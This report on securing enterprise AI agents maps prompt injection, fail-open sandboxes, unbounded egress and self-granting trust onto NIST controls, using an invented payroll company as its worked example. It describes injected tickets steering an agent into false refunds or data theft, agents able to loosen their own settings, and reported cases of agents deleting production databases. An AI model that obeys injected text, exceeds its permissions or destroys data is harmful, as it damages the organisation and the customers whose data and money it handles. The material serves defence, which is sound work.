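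NIST (2026) plans five volumes. The first explains the method, and the others cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. The agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, comes last and will cover single agents and groups of agents. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the government's 2026 financial year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. It plans to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

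The project appears to be late. Its NIST page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and lists only the concept paper and the outline, with no public draft of any volume. NIST renamed the project the same day, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned use cases are the same, and NIST did not alter earlier documents, so a search for the overlays needs both names.

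The outline suggests that the overlays will supply some of what the Five Eyes guidance lacks. For each control, NIST proposes to state whether its standard set for moderate-risk systems already includes it, when in the system's life it applies, what assumptions it rests on, and which known attack it addresses. Some entries will recommend values for settings that the catalogue leaves open. A security team could check such entries one at a time, which is hard to do with advice to audit "regularly".

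The overlays will cover only the additional measures that AI requires, because NIST assumes that an organisation already has the standard set in place. The outline can't replace the agent volume because it covers predictive systems, such as one that forecasts when a machine will break down. It lists controls for fail-safe procedures and for preventing data theft, but it doesn't adapt them to a program that chooses its own commands.

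### Who is responsible for what

Some controls are available only to the vendor and others only to the customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, takes up this question in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief of 3 June. It divides responsibility for an agent's security among five groups:

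- Developers of the underlying models anticipate how people will use them, help others to add safeguards, and work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning.
- Deployers, who offer an agent to users, can sandbox it, give it few privileges, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate.
- Tool and harness providers supply parts of the system. A harness is roughly what an agent runtime is.
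- Third parties, such as shops and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- Users choose what to use an agent for and which permissions to give it.

The Forum holds that guidance should fit the layers each group directly controls. This principle is sound, since the agent platform IBM tested left safeguards to customers who couldn't change its containers or network.

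The list is weakest on runtime makers. The Forum gives developers, deployers and users things to do or decide, but only defines the tool and harness providers. Yet the runtime was at fault in many of the vulnerabilities so far, including CVE-2026-33068 in Claude Code and the sandbox switch in OpenClaude. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement, so it could easily have given harness providers those duties. It could also have asked them to choose safe defaults. An administrator can turn on `failIfUnavailable`, but only Anthropic can make it the default, which would protect customers who have never heard of it. The gap is convenient for the several Forum members that make both the model and the runtime.

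The Forum is more specific than the Five Eyes agencies about technical controls. It says that sandboxing, limits on file access and network egress policy determine what an agent can reach and whether data can leave. These controls should operate outside the model's reasoning, where injected text can't override them. The Forum also describes CaMeL, a research design that turns a user's request into a small restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted data can't silently take over the commands.

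The two documents differ most on human approval. The agencies rely on it for high-impact actions, egress and log deletion. The Forum supports it for high-stakes or irreversible steps, but warns that people may click through the prompts without considering them, creating an "illusion of oversight". Anthropic's test of approval prompts gives some support to that warning, so an organisation that follows the agencies' advice should require few approvals.

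### The low-risk limit and actual use

The Forum also accepts that skilled users who tolerate more risk may use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should not, although their guidance opens by noting that agents already operate increasingly in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA's (2026) release notice also describes agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

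There seems to be no reliable figure for how many have passed it. The number would depend heavily on what counts as low risk. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't say where low risk ends.

The assistant IBM tested could reach other customers' code while fixing small bugs, a task that sounds low-risk. Much ordinary use of coding agents falls outside the limit when judged by what the agent can reach. Organisations should therefore apply the limit to an agent's access as well as its task. They can then comply without abandoning agents, because an agent in a container that holds one repository and no production keys can do much less harm.

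The agencies are not entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk work. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Neither measure would be necessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk work. In their conclusion they advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that some organisations will move on to others. The most sensible interpretation is that low-risk work should be the default, and that anything beyond it needs a deliberate decision by someone accountable for the result.

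Incident records support the agencies' caution. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them, a system failed without any attacker, as when the Replit agent deleted the database during a freeze on changes. People or organisations suffered harm in 87 of these cases. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because people rarely publish harmless failures, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. But the cases do show that keeping attackers out is not enough to make an agent safe for work that an organisation can't undo.

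## Mapping the four classes onto an enterprise's existing controls

The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. A security team that accepts this advice still has to work out which control covers each weakness, and whether that control works for a program that chooses its own commands.

Many teams refer to controls by their numbers in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The numbers below come from Revision 5. A number in brackets marks an enhancement to a basic control. For example, SC-7 covers the protection of a network's boundary, and SC-7(5) adds that the boundary should block all traffic except what has been permitted. A minor release on 27 August 2025 changed only one control in the mapping, IR-4, and only its list of related controls. NIST has not yet published the agent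 volume of its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), so for now companies have to adapt the controls themselves.

### Two agents in one company

Take an invented company that sells payroll software to 3,000 small businesses. Its 240 developers each have Claude Code on their laptop. Its support department has a second agent that triages about 1,000 tickets a day. This agent reads each ticket, decides how urgent it is and who should handle it, and answers simple questions. It can also refund up to $200 without a person's approval. The security team begins by listing what each agent can use and reach:

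| | Coding agent | Ticket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | 240 laptops: 200 with macOS or Linux, 40 with native Windows | One container in the company's cloud |
| Tools | Shell, file editing, web pages, an MCP server for the bug tracker | Read a ticket, look up a customer, assign a ticket, send a reply, issue a refund |
| Credentials | The developer's own, for the code repository, cloud account and package registry | A service account for the help desk and customer database; a payment key |
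| Inputs | Company code, outside libraries, bug reports, web pages | Tickets and attachments from anyone with an email address |
| Network routes | The whole internet and the office network | The whole internet and the company's internal services |
| Settings files | Central policy, the developer's home folder, each project folder | A policy file in the container image; a tool list that support managers edit on a web page |

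NIST control CM-8 already requires an inventory of system components, and CM-8(4) adds the person or role responsible for each. But an ordinary inventory might record the coding agent in a single line, with a version number and a list of machines. That helps find laptops that need an update, but it doesn't show what the agent can do on them.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) defines an agent's *effective authority* as everything it can cause with its combination of tools, credentials, connections and network access, minus whatever its controls reliably block. No single row of the table shows this. A password on a laptop is much more dangerous when the agent there can also run commands and contact any server.

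In the invented company, the inventory shows that 30 laptops still hold production database passwords from an old project. It also shows that the ticket agent's payment key can send money to any account, although the agent only needs to refund card payments. A list of software versions would not have revealed either problem.

### The mapping

The next table matches each class to controls the company may already run:

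| Class | Existing controls | What an agent changes | Evidence to collect | Safe acceptance test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | SI-10 (input validation); CM-7 (least functionality) | The model writes the command, and strangers' text can influence the model | Operations each agent may request; refused requests | Ask for a harmless operation that is not on the agent's list; the runtime should refuse | Developer tools team; support systems team |
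| Fail-open isolation | SC-39 (process isolation); SC-24 (fail in known state); SC-7(18) (fail secure) | The agent may keep working when its sandbox is missing | Dated sandbox test results from every machine | Start the agent on a spare machine without the sandbox software; it should stop or refuse to run commands | Device management team; cloud team |
| Unbounded egress | SC-7(5) (deny by default); SC-7(10) (prevent exfiltration); AC-4 (information flow) | A trusted internal program sends the traffic, but outsiders can steer it | Permitted destinations, with reasons; blocked connections for each agent | Have the agent request a blank page on a company-owned site that is not on its list; the request should fail | Network security team |
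| Self-granting trust | AC-6 (least privilege); CM-5 (restrictions on change); CM-6 (configuration settings) | The agent may run under an account that can change its rules | Approved settings, actual settings and a log of changes | On a test machine, ask the agent to add a blank line to its protected settings file; the write should fail | Device management team; support systems team |
| All four | AU-12 (audit records); IR-4 (incident handling) | A log may name the account but not the text that led to the action | Job number, prompt, tool calls and approvals | Have a colleague reconstruct a harmless job from the logs, then practise switching the agent off | Security operations team |

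The model may decline a test request itself, which leaves the control untested. The tester should look in the logs for a refusal by the runtime, the operating system or the firewall. If there is none because the model declined, the tester has to repeat the test with a plainer request.

In CM-4(2), NIST requires organisations to verify after a system change that the affected controls still work as intended. A new version of an agent is such a change, so the company should repeat these tests for each version and automate them wherever it can.

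Where a cell names two teams, each is responsible for one agent. The company should still write down one person's name for each agent and row. Otherwise the device team and the developers may each assume that the other checks the sandbox.

### Where a company can comply and stay exposed

Several of these controls fit agents only if the company interprets them strictly. The clearest case is SC-39, in which NIST requires a separate execution domain for each running process. An ordinary operating system can provide this by giving each process its own memory, so an auditor could mark SC-39 as met on a laptop where the coding agent can read every file the developer owns. NIST mentions sandboxing as one way to isolate processes, but the company has to specify that it requires a sandbox.

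CM-7(6) is a better basis for that decision. This enhancement requires user-installed software that the organisation specifies to run in a confined environment with limited privileges. NIST intended it for programs of doubtful origin. A coding agent runs code from strangers even if its vendor is reputable, so the same precaution makes sense.

SC-24 is the natural place for a rule about missing sandboxes, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide which failures the control covers and what state the system should enter. The company could specify that the agent runs no commands if the sandbox can't start, and enforce this on its laptops with `failIfUnavailable`. Without such an entry, a company could have SC-24 in its security plan and still have an agent that fails open.

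SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", covers only boundary devices such as firewalls, routers and gateways. It requires the ticket agent's outgoing traffic to stop if the company's proxy fails, but it doesn't cover a missing sandbox package on a developer's laptop.

For command injection, NIST recommends in SI-10(6) a parameterised interface, which keeps data separate from code so that the data can't change what a command does. This suits the ticket agent well, because its lookup operation takes a customer number and the runtime can reject anything else. The coding agent's shell accepts whole commands, so there is no fixed command to separate the data from. CM-7 limits systems to essential capabilities, which is a good reason never to give the ticket agent a shell. Developers need the coding agent to have one, so the company has to rely more on confinement for that agent.

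SC-7(5) covers outgoing as well as incoming traffic. However, a company that blocks most incoming connections may have a broad exception that lets staff browse the web, and an agent on a laptop gets the same access. SC-7(10) requires regular tests of whether data can get out, a useful practice that companies may overlook. AC-4 goes further than a list of destinations by regulating which information may travel where, even over a permitted connection. NIST also applies AC-4 to DNS, the lookup traffic that some egress policies omit.

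NIST's AC-6 control applies least privilege to programs that act for users as well as to users. AC-6(10) requires systems to prevent ordinary users from performing privileged functions, which include disabling or altering security controls. If the company treats its agents as ordinary users, an agent that can edit its own sandbox settings breaks this rule. CM-5 allows only authorised people to change a system. That restriction can fail unnoticed, because an agent working under an authorised developer's account looks like the developer.

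Separate accounts would help here, and they would also make AU-12 audit records more useful by showing which commands the agent ran. For approvals, NIST control SC-11 (trusted path) lets users communicate with a system's security functions without other programs altering the communication. An approval dialog that the agent can click itself doesn't meet that standard.

The logs become another sensitive database, because the company needs the ticket agent's full prompts to investigate an incident, and those prompts contain customers' payroll details. The company could keep full prompts for 30 days, limit access to a few investigators, and store only the tool calls for longer.

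### One row, two priorities

The company should not give a weakness the same priority everywhere it occurs. For example, both agents can reach the whole internet, but their unbounded egress should not get the same priority.

The ticket agent can look up records for all 3,000 customers, including the bank details of their employees. Anyone with an email address can send it text. If an injected instruction made it send those records to a stranger, the company would have to notify thousands of people and might lose many customers.

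Fixing this also takes little work. The agent needs to contact only the help desk, the customer database, the payment service and the model provider. The network team permits those four destinations, blocks everything else, and confirms that a request for the company's blank test page fails. After that, the agent should rarely attempt a blocked connection, so the security operations team can investigate every attempt.

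With a destination list in place, the reply is the last way data can leave. A stranger could open a ticket and try to get another customer's details in the answer. AC-4 covers this too. The runtime, not the model, should choose the recipient from the customer record, and the lookup operation should return data only about the customer who opened the ticket. If the ticket comes from an unknown address, the lookup should return nothing.

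Outbound limits for the coding agent are less urgent and harder to set. Once the company removes the old production passwords, most laptops hold source code and keys the company can replace. A leak would still be serious but would not directly expose payroll records. Developers also need documentation, libraries and services that nobody can list in advance. If two weeks of logs showed 600 destinations, a strict list would interrupt people constantly. The team could permit the 40 most used, have a person approve each new destination, and reduce the number of prompts as the list improves.

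This ranking depends on what an agent can access, not on its type. The coding agents on those 30 laptops belong in the same urgent group as the ticket agent until the company removes the production passwords from the laptops.

For command injection, the order is reversed. The ticket agent has only five fixed operations and no shell, while the coding agent can run any command and works on software that the company ships to 3,000 businesses. An injected command that quietly altered that software could harm far more people than one that damaged a single laptop.

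Salomon and colleagues suggest setting priorities by factors such as the possible impact, the systems the agent can reach, how independently it works, how well the company can observe it, and how far its authority exceeds what its usual tasks require. They don't claim to have a validated score. A company should also consider how easily strangers can supply text to the agent, which their list leaves out and which is one of the main differences between these two.

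### A permitted tool and an unauthorised refund

Even if the company puts all these controls in place and they all work, the ticket agent can still become a confused deputy. The agent now has its own account and is limited to five operations and four destinations, but a stranger's ticket could cause the model to issue a refund that nobody is owed. The payment service would pay it because the request is well formed and comes from an agent whose role includes refunds.

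*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines how common agent software handles this situation. It distinguishes *capability gating*, which determines which tools an agent has, from *per-call authorisation*, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. Giving the ticket agent a refund tool is capability gating, while deciding whether it may refund $180 to this customer for this payment is per-call authorisation.

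Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public source code of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let developers limit which tools or actions an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised before carrying it out. For example, a framework may check that an account number is text, but not whether the agent should pay that account. Developers can add a check or a human approval step, but they have to know that they need one.

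Mellafe Zuvic simulated a merchant and supplied a tool call that a compromised model might produce to change the account that receives the merchant's money. LangChain's default code carried out the call. ScopeGate, a checking program he wrote, refused the same call because the new account was not on the operator's list.

ScopeGate allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, any restricted values are on the permitted lists, and any amount is below a ceiling. It can also require an identifier that prevents the same payment from going through twice. If any check fails or causes an error, ScopeGate refuses the call. No language model takes part in the decision, and the rules must come from a source that no model can write to. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the call could also change the rules, which would be self-granting trust.

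In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared calls that broke its rules. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that had 40 attempts and learned the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These are good results, but the same person wrote the program and the prepared attacks. An early version also failed open, because an amount that was not a valid number got past the ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed the error during testing. A company that writes its own checker should expect similar mistakes and test it with invalid values as well as forbidden ones.

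The choice of model affects how often the company will need such a check. In a related test of 27 models, 12 inexpensive ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading ones, though some leading models also had high rates. The test counted attempts in a sandbox in response to one researcher's attacks, so these rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. A company that handles 1,000 tickets a day has a reason to choose an inexpensive model, and these results are a reason to put stricter checks around it.

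Per-call checks don't limit total losses. If the company permits refunds of up to $200, 100 false claims could cost it $20,000. The company should also cap total daily refunds and refund only payments the customer made, to the card used for the payment. Even then, software can't always tell whether a customer deserves a refund.

### Weaknesses that no patch removes

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these defaults vulnerabilities or propose a CVE for any of them. The frameworks work as documented and leave authorisation to the developer. A company could therefore install every security update and still have these defaults.

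Salomon and colleagues describe a real case in which three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the developers' agents deleted tables from production systems. The company lost nothing because the tables happened to be temporary ones that the developers had recently created and planned to rebuild.

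Under the company's rules, the deletions were not incidents, because they were authorised and harmless. But nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table instead. Closing the two alerts would not have removed the credentials or added the missing approvals, and the next task might have caused a different kind of damage. A vulnerability scanner would have found nothing, because no product was at fault.

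Salomon and colleagues use the term *agentic posture vulnerability* for a lasting combination of access and settings that lets an agent cause serious effects during work the company expects it to do. The effect must also go beyond the task, lack a check that should come first, or leave too little evidence for the company to govern what the agent does. Claude Code's fallback when its sandbox can't start could qualify on a laptop with access to important systems. Because the fallback is a documented default, even a fully updated laptop can have it.

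They propose one record for each such gap, which stays open until someone fixes the gap or formally accepts the risk. The record for the invented company's old passwords might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | Coding agents on 30 laptops can change the production database without a separate approval |
| Expected work | Fixing bugs and running tests, neither of which needs production access |
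| Evidence | Passwords from the inventory; agent settings; database logs |
| Owner | Head of the database team |
| Change | Remove the passwords; give read-only access on request, for one day at a time |
| Proof of closure | A harmless write to an empty test table fails from all 30 laptops |

The last row is the most valuable part of the proposal. An alert may stop appearing only because the agents have had different tasks lately. The company can't know it has closed the gap until it has tested every affected machine.

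The authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that conventional tools miss something. They can't publish the records behind their example and don't estimate how common such gaps are. They predict that their records would lead to more fixes and fewer repeat problems, but haven't tested this. Their basic point doesn't depend on their data, though, because patch management finds products with known flaws, and their example involved no such flaw.

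### Finer rules for existing controls

A sceptical security manager could reply that none of this calls for a new discipline. Companies managed excessive permissions and unsafe settings long before they had agents. Both papers partly support this view. Salomon and colleagues write that their term doesn't describe a new class of underlying weakness. Mellafe Zuvic traces the remedy to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every use of authority.

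NIST's catalogue already contains suitable controls. Under AC-3(7), access depends on a person's role, which is too coarse for the refund problem. AC-3(13) lets access also depend on the action, the resource and the circumstances, such as whether someone wants to read or delete, how sensitive a document is, and the time of day. The company could use it to allow a refund only for a payment linked to the open ticket, and only up to the amount paid. AC-3(3) covers mandatory access control, which can keep an agent from loosening its own restrictions.

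Eykholt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their penetration tests. They consider role-based access control insufficient for agents because an agent's actions vary with external text. They recommend access rules based on the user, repository owner, data sensitivity, tool and task. Security teams have used both kinds of access control for years.

The catalogue also addresses weaknesses without a CVE. Under CM-6, an organisation documents and approves every departure from its secure settings and monitors changes to those settings. CA-5 covers the plan for correcting known weaknesses. The invented company could add the record about its old passwords to that plan instead of buying a separate system.

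The sceptic is right about the catalogue but may be too confident that a company's own controls will handle agents. A control that exists on paper, or works for conventional software, may have little effect on an agent until someone makes it more specific, as the monitoring in IBM's GitHub test showed. That means deciding which failures SC-24 covers, which values a refund may contain, and which settings an agent may never change. This is ordinary security work, but it takes time and some knowledge of how agents behave.

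Precise rules are also much easier to write for some agents than for others. The ticket agent has five operations, so a developer could write and test limits for all of them in a few days. The coding agent's shell can do too many things to cover this way, so the company can set exact rules only for a few important actions, such as publishing the product, and has to rely on a sandbox and limited credentials for the rest.

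Even with good rules, existing controls can't determine what a developer meant by a request. When she asks an agent to clean up a test database, no access rule records which tables she had in mind. Salomon and colleagues suggest comparing each proposed effect with the request, the ticket and company policy, and sending it for review if these don't settle the question. That is sensible for rare, serious actions, but for everyday commands it would produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them. Existing controls can still limit the damage from a misunderstanding.

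### An order of work

Suppose the company can spare two people for six weeks. They can't implement every control for both agents in that time, so they should start with work that prevents the most harm for the least effort:

1. Update both agents and remove access they don't need. The team deletes the old production passwords and replaces the payment key with one that can only issue refunds. This comes first because it reduces the damage from all four classes, and from honest mistakes, without anyone having to predict how an agent will go wrong. It also needs little upkeep.

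2. Restrict the ticket agent's network access, replies and refunds. Strangers write to this agent all day, and it can reach the company's most sensitive data. With only four destinations and five operations, the work is small for the risk it removes.

3. Give each agent its own identity in the logs, record its tool calls, and rehearse switching it off. Nobody can recreate missing logs after an incident. The records will also show which destinations and commands the developers' agents really use, which the team needs to know for the later steps.

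4. Apply central settings to the laptops. These should turn on the sandbox, stop the agent if the sandbox can't start, and keep the settings out of the agent's reach. A single configuration addresses both fail-open isolation and self-granting trust. The team can begin with the 200 macOS and Linux laptops while the 40 Windows users move to WSL2.

5. Limit the coding agent's outgoing traffic. By now the team has several weeks of logs from which to build the list, so it will block less legitimate work than if it had started here.

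6. Improve command filters and the screening of inputs. Both catch some mistakes and attacks, but they leave gaps and need constant maintenance, so they should not take time from the earlier steps.

The order depends on what the inventory shows. If the developers can't do their jobs without production access, the fourth step should move up to second, at least for their laptops. If the ticket agent could only sort tickets, and couldn't issue refunds or access payroll data, the team could secure the laptops before the agent.

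Some of this work will be unfinished after six weeks. For each remaining gap, the team should record who accepted the risk, what protection exists in the meantime, and when the acceptance expires. For example, the Windows laptops might get a 60-day exception, during which their agents have no production access. When the exception expires, someone with budget authority has to renew it or pay for the fix.
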